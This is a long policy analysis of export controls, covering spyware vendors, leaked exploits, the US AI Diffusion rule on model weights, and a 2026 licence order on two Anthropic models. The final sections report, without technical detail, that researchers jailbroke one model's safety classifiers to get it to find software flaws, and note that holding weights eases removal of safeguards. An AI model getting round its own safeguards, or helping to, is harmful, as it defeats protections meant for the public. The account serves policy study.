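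In Israel, the defence ministry must approve foreign sales of Pegasus, NSO's spyware for phones. NSO said in 2021 that it had 60 customers in 40 countries, all government agencies. Journalists reported in 2022 that Israel had used these approvals to win diplomatic support from governments that wanted Pegasus. They also reported that Israel had refused to let Ukraine buy it for fear of Russia's reaction. If both reports are right, Israeli officials could stop a sale, but they seem to have worried more about relations with Russia than about the risk to journalists in the countries that bought Pegasus.

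A customer that Italy turned away had other sellers to try. *Spyware vendors use 0-days and n-days against popular platforms* (Lecigne, 2023) reported that Google was tracking more than 30 companies that sold exploits or surveillance tools to governments, and that they supplied states unable to develop the tools themselves. A later Google report, *Buying Spying*, put the number at around 40, though Google may simply have found more of the existing companies.

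### One company in several countries

Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence officer, built Intellexa, a group of companies that sold the phone spyware Predator. He first worked from Cyprus. In 2019 he showed a journalist a van full of surveillance equipment, and the Cypriot police opened an investigation. The business then moved to Greece. When the US government put the group on the Entity List in July 2023, it had to name four companies, one each in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia.

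Each EU state issues its own licences, so a group with offices in three of them can apply to whichever it expects to be most willing to approve the export. Greece acknowledged in 2022 that it had licensed the export of Intellexa's Predator spyware to Madagascar.

Intellexa's structure is common in the industry. *Mythical Beasts* (2024), from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, mapped 435 companies, investors and individuals in 42 countries through the end of 2023, and found that vendors often had owners and partners in other jurisdictions. An update raised the total to 561 in 46 countries, according to The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024*. These totals include suppliers, holding companies and former employees, so the increase partly reflects what the researchers had learned and is a poor measure of how much spyware companies sold.

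In the podcast *The State of the Spyware Industry with Jen Roberts and Sarah Graham* (Sherman, Roberts and Graham, 2025), Sherman interviews the two researchers about "strategic jurisdiction hopping" and how spyware companies change countries, names and corporate structures. An official who has refused a company a license may not recognize it when it applies again under a new name. Name changes also make the refusal reports that Wassenaar members share with one another less useful.

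Brokers and resellers make the final customer harder to identify. In *Mythical Beasts*, Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold (2026) map what these intermediaries do and call for more precise rules, because some intermediaries also support legitimate security research and defence.

### Tools that escaped their owners

The NSA never applied for a licence to export EternalBlue, an exploit it had developed for Microsoft Windows, because it intended to keep the exploit for itself. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it online. How the group obtained it is still not publicly known. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many computers still lacked it on 12 May, when the WannaCry attack began using EternalBlue to spread, locking people's files and demanding a ransom. The attack hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals.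 The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, the hacking-tools subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris. On 29 October 2025 he pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets. Over three years he had stolen eight exploit components that his employer meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He sold them to a Russian broker under written contracts that also promised him regular payments for support.

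The sales were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, or at most half a million dollars per component. Williams admitted that they cost his employer $35 million. On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury goods.

On the same day, the US government imposed sanctions on the broker, Operation Zero, and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* reports that American officials allege Operation Zero resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorized user. The sanctions freeze any property the company has within US jurisdiction and generally forbid Americans to deal with it, but they can't recover copies of the stolen tools.

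The restriction on who could buy Trenchant's tools was stricter than most export licences, and the company had strong commercial reasons to enforce it. It still failed for three years because a senior manager was willing to break it. Export law added little for prosecutors in this case, since stealing the tools was already a serious crime.

### Exploits with a second user

Between November 2023 and July 2024, hackers used Mongolian government websites to attack visitors' devices. In *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits*, Lecigne (2024) reported that Google suspected APT29, a group backed by the Russian state, and that the hackers used the same exploits as Intellexa and NSO. The attacks worked only on devices without the latest updates.

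The match does not prove that either company sold anything to Russia. The Russian hackers might have bought the exploits from someone who also supplied the spyware companies, stolen them, or copied them from an earlier attack. Only a direct sale by the companies would have required a spyware export licence, and the Wassenaar entries do not list exploits themselves.

At least three groups used a collection of iPhone exploits named Coruna in 2025. In February Google found parts of it in an operation by a customer of a surveillance company. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group used it against people in Ukraine, and by the end of the year criminals operating from China were using it on fake finance websites to steal cryptocurrency. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) counts 23 exploits in the collection. It does not establish how they spread but suggests an active market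 in second-hand exploits.

Apple had fixed one of the flaws in January 2024, 13 months before Google first saw the collection in use. The exploits remained useful because many people don't update their phones. Apple's updates did more to limit the later users than any licence could, since a licence binds only the company that receives it, not a thief or a criminal who buys the exploits through resale.

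### Measures beyond the licence

From 2021, governments also began to restrict what spyware companies could buy, whom they could serve and where their managers could travel.

| Date | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | US Entity List, NSO and the Israeli company Candiru | Suppliers need a licence to send them American goods or software |
| November 2021 | Israel's shorter list of permitted customer countries | Israeli companies reportedly may sell cyber tools to 37 countries instead of 102 |
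| March 2023 | US executive order | American agencies may not use commercial spyware that poses certain security or human rights risks |
| February 2024 | US visa restrictions | People involved in the misuse of spyware can be refused entry |
| March 2024 | US sanctions on Dilian and companies in the Intellexa group | Americans may not do business with them, and their US property is frozen |

The US government added NSO and Candiru to its export blacklist on 3 November 2021 for allegedly supplying spyware that foreign governments used to "maliciously target" journalists, activists and others (Stempel, 2021, *US Court Rejects Israeli Firm's Immunity From Facebook Suit Over Malware*). Officials normally refuse licences to supply the two companies, under a policy called a presumption of denial (Techdirt, 2021, *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist*).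 The listing made it harder for NSO to get the American technology it needed to run its business, but did not forbid anyone to buy its Pegasus spyware.

Within weeks of the listing, the credit rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on about $500 million of debt. In August 2022 NSO's chief executive stepped down and the company cut about 100 of its 700 jobs. L3Harris discussed buying NSO's technology that year but withdrew after the White House objected.

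It is hard to say how much of this the listing caused. NSO already had heavy debts, and newspapers in several countries had published a joint investigation of Pegasus in July 2021. In the same month as the American listing, Israel shortened its list of permitted customer countries, reportedly dropping Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Mexico and Morocco. This was an ordinary licensing measure, taken without any new international agreement. If the reports are accurate, it removed about two thirds of the permitted countries, which suggests that Israel's earlier approvals had been a choice.

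### WhatsApp's lawsuit

WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 for using its service to attack about 1,400 users. NSO argued that it was immune because it worked for foreign governments, but an American appeals court rejected the argument in November 2021. Microsoft, Google and Cisco supported WhatsApp. Unlike a dissident abroad, these companies could afford years of litigation against a spyware maker.

In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for its losses and about $167 million in punitive damages against NSO. The judge, Phyllis Hamilton, found the punitive award excessive and limited it to nine times the compensation (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). This brought the final judgment to $4,447,190 (Mealey's, 2025, *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit*). Hamilton also issued a permanent injunction barring NSO from targeting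 WhatsApp.

NSO seemed to fear the injunction more than the damages. It told the judge that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*. The claim suggests that access to WhatsApp was worth far more to NSO than the $4.4 million in damages, though NSO had an obvious reason to exaggerate and was still operating a year later. In December 2025 the judge refused to suspend the injunction during NSO's appeal. The appeal was still pending in May 2026, when the Committee to Protect Journalists and ten other groups asked the court to uphold the order (CPJ, 2026).

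The injunction has been hard to enforce. Citizen Lab's *WhatsApp Accuses NSO of Fresh Pegasus Targeting* (2026) noted that WhatsApp accused NSO of new attacks on its users in June 2026. A security engineer at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, said he had found 23 new accounts with features that the company associated with NSO. WhatsApp didn't want to explain in detail how he had found them, because that could help spyware makers avoid detection.

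On 16 October Judge Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt. She found too little "clear and convincing evidence" and said WhatsApp had taken a calculated risk by limiting the detail it provided (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). She also held that her order clearly forbade NSO to create new accounts but did not clearly forbid it to use accounts it already had (Dreid, 2026, *NSO Avoids Contempt As WhatsApp Says It's Still Hacking*). WhatsApp could ask for clearer wording, but the problem with the evidence would remain. Apple had dropped its case against NSO in September 2024 rather than risk exposing security information.

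Individual victims, such as foreign journalists hacked abroad, may also struggle to sue a spyware maker in the United States. This month a federal judge dismissed a suit by Salvadoran journalists against NSO because they had not adequately alleged that the company did anything wrong in California (Lyskawa (2026), in *Judge Axes Salvadoran Journalists' NSO Spying Suit*).

Even a perfectly enforced injunction would protect people only on WhatsApp. Citizen Lab found signs of Pegasus dating from December 2025 and January 2026, after the injunction, on a Serbian student activist's iPhone. The attack came through Apple's iMessage, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone*. The researchers believe Apple had fixed the flaw by April 2025, so an update would probably have protected the student.

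### American owners and buyers

The Entity List didn't stop Americans from buying NSO. In October 2025 the company confirmed that a group of American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds had acquired a controlling stake. NSO remained under Israeli export regulation and soon appointed David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, as executive chairman.

American money had been moving into the industry before then. The Record counted 31 American investors in spyware companies in 2024, up from 11 a year earlier. It counted 26 in Israel. Schneier (2025), in *Surveying the Global Spyware Market*, quotes the same research as finding 12 American investors in its first edition and 20 new ones in its second. The two counts differ slightly but show the same trend, and neither includes how much each investor put in.

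The researchers think this investment undermines American efforts to control abusive spyware. Lawfare's *Good News* argues instead that American investors give Washington more power over the industry. Washington has more ways to pressure an owner in Los Angeles than one in Cyprus. But American owners can also lobby for fewer restrictions and offer their product to American agencies, so the outcome depends on what the government wants from them.

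The US government has also been a spyware customer. In September 2024 Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, an Israeli-founded spyware company. The Biden administration suspended the contract the following month to check whether it complied with the 2023 order, and the Trump administration lifted the suspension in August 2025. The order did not ban all commercial spyware, so an agency may buy a product that officials judge safe enough.

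The United States has both lifted and imposed sanctions. In December 2025 the Treasury removed three people connected with Intellexa from its sanctions list, saying the three had taken steps to separate themselves from the group. Two months later it added Operation Zero, a Russian broker that had bought stolen American tools. Techdirt reported that in September 2026 members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to put Appin, an Indian hack-for-hire company, on the Entity List. These cases are too few to show a general policy, but American officials acted firmly against Operation Zero while again allowing the use of Paragon's tools.

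Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to get governments, companies and researchers to agree on limits to the trade in hacking tools. Israel did not join the opening declaration. In April 2025 more than 20 governments supported a code of practice that covers how states buy and use these tools as well as how they license exports. Unlike the Wassenaar entries, the code addresses the demand for spyware, but it is voluntary, so a government that wants to hack a journalist's phone loses nothing by staying out.

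### The instrument or the will to use it

Italy and Israel could have refused the licensed sales under their existing laws. Italy revoked a licence covering 46 countries when it changed its mind, and Israel reportedly removed 65 countries from its list of approved countries within a month of the American blacklisting of NSO, which threatened its relations with Washington. The governments failed to stop these sales because they valued the business and the diplomatic favours more than the people whose phones the customers would hack.

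Refusing licences would not have stopped every customer, since some would have gone to another of the dozens of vendors, and a company like Intellexa could have looked for a friendlier country. But customers who can't write their own spyware can't go long without a vendor, because each software update may disable the exploits they have bought. If the main exporting countries had refused the same customers, they could probably have caused long delays, but they never tried this together, so nobody knows how long the delays would have been.

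Licensing was the wrong tool for stolen and reused exploits, since no export official could have stopped the Shadow Brokers or Williams. Governments still contributed to both cases. The NSA kept a flaw in Windows secret for its own use, and Trenchant developed its tools for the US government and its allies. As long as governments pay for exploits, companies and agencies will hold stocks of them that someone can steal, even if export licences go only to deserving customers.

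## How did the United States try to control the weights of AI models?

The weights of an AI model could spread through a single leak, as EternalBlue did when it reached attackers around the world. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the US government added model weights to its export control list. The main provisions of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) were a limit on how many advanced chips most countries could buy and a licence requirement for sending the weights of the most powerful closed models to any country. Closed models are those whose developers keep the weights to themselves.

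BIS had practical reasons for controlling the weights. A model's basic design is often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, but the model produces nonsense until training has set its weights. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips several months. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping to make, say, a biological weapon.

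In the terms used for encryption, BIS was aiming at delay. It wanted time to study each generation of models and develop protections before the weights spread, and it did not expect to keep any model from the rest of the world forever. It wrote that increasingly powerful models would keep appearing abroad and that controls on models behind the leading edge would be ineffective.

### What the entry covered

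The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of any closed model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. The count included later rounds of training as well as the first, but not data collection.

The rule explains the count with a simple network. Each piece of training data passes forward through the network, which takes two operations per weight, and then backward to work out how to adjust the weights, which takes four. Training a network with N weights on D pieces of data therefore takes 6 × N × D operations. By this formula, a model with a trillion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion pieces of data.

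BIS also anticipated that developers could get around the threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model can gain much of the large model's ability with far fewer operations. Under the rule, if more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to add the operations that produced the data to its own total. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations that trained it. A small model trained mostly on the unpublished output of a closed model that had taken 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train would therefore have counted as taking more than 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations itself.

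### Who could have the file

BIS would normally refuse a licence unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Recipients headquartered in those places could store the weights without a licence almost anywhere except in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, if they met specified security conditions. An American developer could therefore keep its weights in its own data centre in Warsaw. It could not normally give them to a Polish company, because Poland was not among the ten of the European Union's 27 members that counted as partners.

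These security conditions applied only to weights sent abroad. A developer that kept its weights in California did not have to meet them, so the rule did little to prevent theft within the United States, where most of the weights presumably were.

Because BIS classed weights as technology, sharing them with a foreign engineer inside the United States would have been a deemed export. The rule exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or one of the 18 partners. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American laboratory could have worked with the weights without a licence, but a visiting student might have needed one. Without the exemption, the laboratories would have needed licences for many of their staff.

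The rule also covered models that Americans had no part in making. A French company that trained a closed model above the threshold in France, on chips subject to American export law, would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a Swiss bank. BIS would normally have refused. Fine-tuning the model afterwards on other chips would not have changed this. BIS justified the extension by saying that nobody could train at this scale without advanced chips and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology. A company with enough chips from outside American jurisdiction could have trained a model that the rule did not cover.

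Foreign customers could still use any model over a network. The Swiss bank could have paid to send questions to the French model and receive answers, as long as the weights stayed where they were. The control therefore restricted business much less than the encryption rules had, because most companies that want an AI model can use it without having the weights, while a company that wanted strong encryption in the 1990s needed its own copy of the program.

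### When someone publishes a better model

The entry had three exclusions. First, it did not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold in January 2025. It judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being, since small companies and independent safety researchers depended on them. Publishing a model's weights needed no licence, as with other published software, so BIS relied on the owners of the most valuable models not wanting to give them away.

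Second, a company could take a published model, train it further and keep the result closed. The new model stayed outside the control if the extra training used no more than 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or a quarter of the figure set by the third exclusion, whichever was higher. (The explanation that precedes the rule gives 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, apparently by mistake, since a quarter of the original threshold is 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.)

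The third exclusion exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best published one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was freely available. The rule set the threshold at the number of operations needed to match the best published model on widely used tests, using the most efficient public training methods. Any closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt.

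Suppose someone publishes a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the best public methods would also need 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, every closed model below that figure leaves the control. But the two numbers can differ:

| Operations used to train the published model | Operations needed to match it with public methods | Closed models released |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, ordinary methods | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Those below 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
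| 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, wasteful methods | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Those below 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 0.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>, secret efficient methods | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Those below 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

In the last case, the published model would itself be below the threshold, but publishing it would free closed models nearly four times its size from control. If its developer also published the training methods, matching the model with public methods would take only 0.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the threshold would not change. Once the threshold had risen, later improvements in training methods could not lower it.

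The publisher's nationality made no difference, so a Chinese company could have removed American models from US export control by publishing a strong model of its own.

Earlier controls had nothing like this. Munitions law ignored foreign availability. Officials who controlled dual-use goods did weigh it, but someone had to persuade them first. Under 4E091, an exporter could classify its own model, using guidance from BIS or an opinion from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask BIS to classify it.

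The exclusion was narrower than the usual test of foreign availability because it counted only published models. If a foreign company had sold an equally good closed model to anyone who paid, American developers would have remained under control while their customers bought the foreign model, as European banks had bought from Brokat. The exclusion could also have released too much because it relied on average test scores. A published model might match a closed one overall but know much less about viruses, and the closed model would still have been released from control.

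### Compute as a measure of danger

BIS wanted to control models by what they could do, but it used training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, as a proxy. It cited research showing that a model's performance depends largely on the number of its weights, the amount of training data and the compute. Developers also set a compute budget before training, so a company could know in advance whether its model would need a licence. Capability tests give results only after training, and developers can dispute whether the tests are valid.

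The bureau set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> because models below it were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources. Government experts expected the next generation of models, above the threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

Like key length, compute gave regulators a single number, but a much less exact one, because compute only tends to rise with ability. The Bureau of Industry and Security described this relationship as holding for a fixed model design, and designs change. When explaining why published models were weaker, the bureau noted that closed developers had secret methods for getting more ability from the same compute. Those methods were a good reason to worry less about published models in 2025, but they also meant that two models trained with the same compute could differ considerably in ability.

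Better training methods would have weakened the threshold over time. If they halved the operations needed for a given ability every year, a developer in 2028 could match a 2025 model at the threshold with an eighth of the operations, and the new model would not be controlled. Developers were also increasing the compute of their largest models several times over each year, so more models would have crossed the threshold unless the compute of published models grew as fast. The rule would still have covered the largest models, but it would have missed a growing number of smaller ones with abilities that had worried BIS in 2025.

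A short round of later training can also make a model much better at a particular task, such as writing computer code, while adding little to the total computing used to train it. The threshold didn't count the computing a model uses to answer a question, although many models do better on hard problems when they use more. BIS said it would consider other measures as they became available. The threshold was defensible as a temporary line, but it needed regular revision, and the rule's only automatic adjustment was upward.

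### Never enforced

Industry and foreign governments objected mainly to the chip limits. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD warned the rule could push countries to buy AI technology from China. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signaled to 120 nations that they could not count on American supplies. The European Commission complained that dozens of countries would drop to "second-tier status". American AI companies also argued that the rule would make them less competitive, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025). The control on weights probably caused less alarm because developers could still sell access to their models over a network.

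In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it planned to rescind the framework and told its officials not to enforce it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that the older chip controls, including those on China, remained in effect.

The announcement did not repeal the framework. After a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren, GAO found that the announcement was not a final action and that the framework was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. But the law firm Pillsbury reports that GAO considered the instruction not to enforce the framework a rule in its own right, which BIS should have sent to Congress and had not. A developer who wanted to send weights to a Polish customer therefore still faced a licence requirement, although officials had promised not to enforce it.

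BIS sent a rule to rescind parts of the framework to the White House for review in February 2026, then withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The repeal came instead in a rule about foreign companies' use of American chips through data centres in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives its effective date as 19 November 2026. That rule removed the regulations that implemented the framework, which BIS said had "never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The control on weights therefore left no record of licences, refusals or violations by which to judge whether it would have worked.

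### The powers that remain

The government could bring the control back. The Export Control Reform Act still authorizes the president to regulate exports of technology and certain activities of Americans, as GAO explains. BIS took the position in 2025 that it could issue rules like the framework without first asking for public comment. BIS can also put foreign AI companies on the Entity List. In May 2025 it warned that it might list companies that trained models for Chinese customers if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

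The November 2026 rule also gives BIS some influence over models through the chips that run them. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), some suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to train or supply models for Chinese companies.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority for all of this. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. A bill to extend BIS's powers had not become law. A similar doubt applies to a model that foreigners use over a network, since they receive its answers but not its weights.

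BIS can send an "is-informed" letter to a single company without publishing a rule or setting a threshold. It probably sent one in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off two of its models.

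## What happened when access to two AI models needed an export licence?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order as an is-informed letter, which Bloomberg published four days later. Earlier controls had covered things a seller hands over, such as a program, a machine or a model's weights, but Anthropic's customers received only answers, and the weights stayed on the servers.

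### One model, two releases

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model, which the company considers better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for defensive security work under the Project Glasswing programme.

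Fable's most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. A classifier can't always distinguish an attacker from a defender, so Anthropic set Fable's to block many requests that were probably harmless. Getting around these safeguards is called a jailbreak, even if the request is harmless and the user gains nothing dangerous. Much of the later dispute was about whether anyone had used a jailbreak to get something dangerous.

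Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in software. Gizmodo reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told federal officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, about the research. Amazon stood to lose from a shutdown, because it is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies the company with computing power.

### Friday evening

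The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, 12 June, and the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic must apply for a licence before it exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

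Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. A Canadian engineer working in Chicago on a temporary visa could therefore no longer use Fable, but a Canadian colleague with a green card could. Anthropic could not reliably check users' citizenship or residency while they were using the models, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its other models available.

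The Commerce Department's order covered even foreigners inside the United States, which left Anthropic no quick way to keep serving Americans. An order covering only people in certain countries would have been easier to obey, because a company can block connections from a country, though imperfectly.

### What the two sides said

Commerce gave no public reason at first. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown officials a serious jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026) contrasts this account with the company's in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" was to blame (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

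In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described a narrow jailbreak technique that had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer could prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a transparent and fair process.

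After two weeks of tests, Anthropic said that several weaker models had found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every other model tested could do that too, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If these results are right, the order withheld an ability that foreigners could already get from a foreign supplier. But Anthropic had an interest in that result, and the government has not published the evaluation behind its decision.

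A jailbreak of Fable also doesn't explain well why the controls covered Mythos. The Glasswing partners already had Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, so they hardly needed a way round Fable's. Officials may have treated the two as one model, or they may have worried about who the partners were. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the government was concerned about partners with close links to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that this account rests on anonymous sources.

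Some people suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and the company was still fighting that decision in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right. His remark doesn't show why Commerce acted, and the letter contained no technical findings that could have settled the question.

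On 18 June four members of the House, from both parties, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other models had the same ability, whether officials had tested them by the same standard, whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before the letter went out, and what the company would have to do to get the order lifted. They wanted answers by 26 June, but no public reply is known.

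### The way back

On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which removed the need for a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organizations on an attached list, to those organizations' foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American institutions, such as large companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable.

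Four days later Commerce lifted the requirement for both models, and Fable's users got it back on 1 July.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| 1 July | The general public | Approved US institutions |

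Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers those instead. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and thought both extraordinarily strong. That view would make the original order harder to understand, but the only account of it comes from Anthropic.

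The conditions went well beyond this repair. In a letter of 30 June quoted by 9to5Mac, Lutnick listed Anthropic's promises to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases. Anthropic separately announced that it would give officials early access to powerful new models, warn them about significant jailbreaks and set aside computing power for their research. Commerce used the control in negotiation, much as it had used the Affiliates Rule with China, and obtained promises about models that did not exist yet.

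Commerce removed the licence requirement after 18 days, without announcing a decision on any licence application. The average wait for a licence in 2025 was much longer. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the final letter set no criteria for bringing the control back and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Anthropic also kept seeking the government's agreement after it no longer needed a licence. On 30 June it said it was still coordinating with officials on giving Mythos to the rest of its Glasswing partners, some of them abroad. In late July only approved American institutions had the model, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Foreign partners were therefore still without it a month after the licence requirement ended.

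### The law behind the letter

BIS had often sent is-informed letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about sales to particular customers in China. Just Security notes that a public rule often followed. The June letter covered every foreigner in the world, and nothing about it appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act, authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce had never used that power, according to an expert cited by the Miami Herald.

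Neither provision fits the order well. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. But the firm knows of no earlier case in which BIS used this ground to require licences for every country. Officials could reply that a rule for China alone would not stop a Chinese agency from opening an account through a company in Singapore. That is a reason to check customers everywhere, but it doesn't explain why a hospital in Toronto needed a licence.

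The House members objected on procedural grounds to the use of the Act, which requires consultation among departments and public notice before officials identify an emerging technology for control. They asked whether Commerce had met either requirement.

Mayer Brown also questions whether a model is "technology". In export law, the word means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as a blueprint that a factory needs to make a machine. Lutnick's letter did not identify the items that people would need Fable or Mythos to develop, produce or use.

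### Is an answer an export?

Even if a model is controlled technology, Anthropic needed a licence only if it exported the model or released it to a foreigner. Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might have been trying to control:

| What needs the licence | Whom the control reaches | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Customers never receive the weights |
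| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who obtain them | The letter named the models and no particular answers |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS had not treated remote use of software as an export |

The government's case is strongest for the weights, because a Brazilian engineer who works directly with them at Anthropic probably receives technology in the legal sense. But requiring a licence for that engineer wouldn't have affected any customers. It might also have kept away some of the people who could repair the safeguards, as Rozenshtein warned. Commerce did not exempt Anthropic's foreign staff until 26 June.

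His more interesting argument is that, because technology is a kind of information, a model's reply could itself be technology if it tells someone how to build a controlled item. For example, the entries on hacking tools include unpublished knowledge of how to develop intrusion software, so a reply that explained how to get an exploit past a phone's defences might count. Under the exceptions in force since 2022, Anthropic could probably send even that reply to most private users in allied countries without a licence, unless it had reason to expect misuse.

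This argument supports requiring a licence only for some answers to some people. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not mention individual answers, and that answers the model has not yet written are at most potential technology.

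The last row of the table matters most to customers, and the published law on it mostly favours Anthropic. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that letting someone use software over a network is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that seeing an item briefly does not necessarily reveal the technology in it, and that a theoretical chance of access is not a release. People who use Fable do not see its weights or design.

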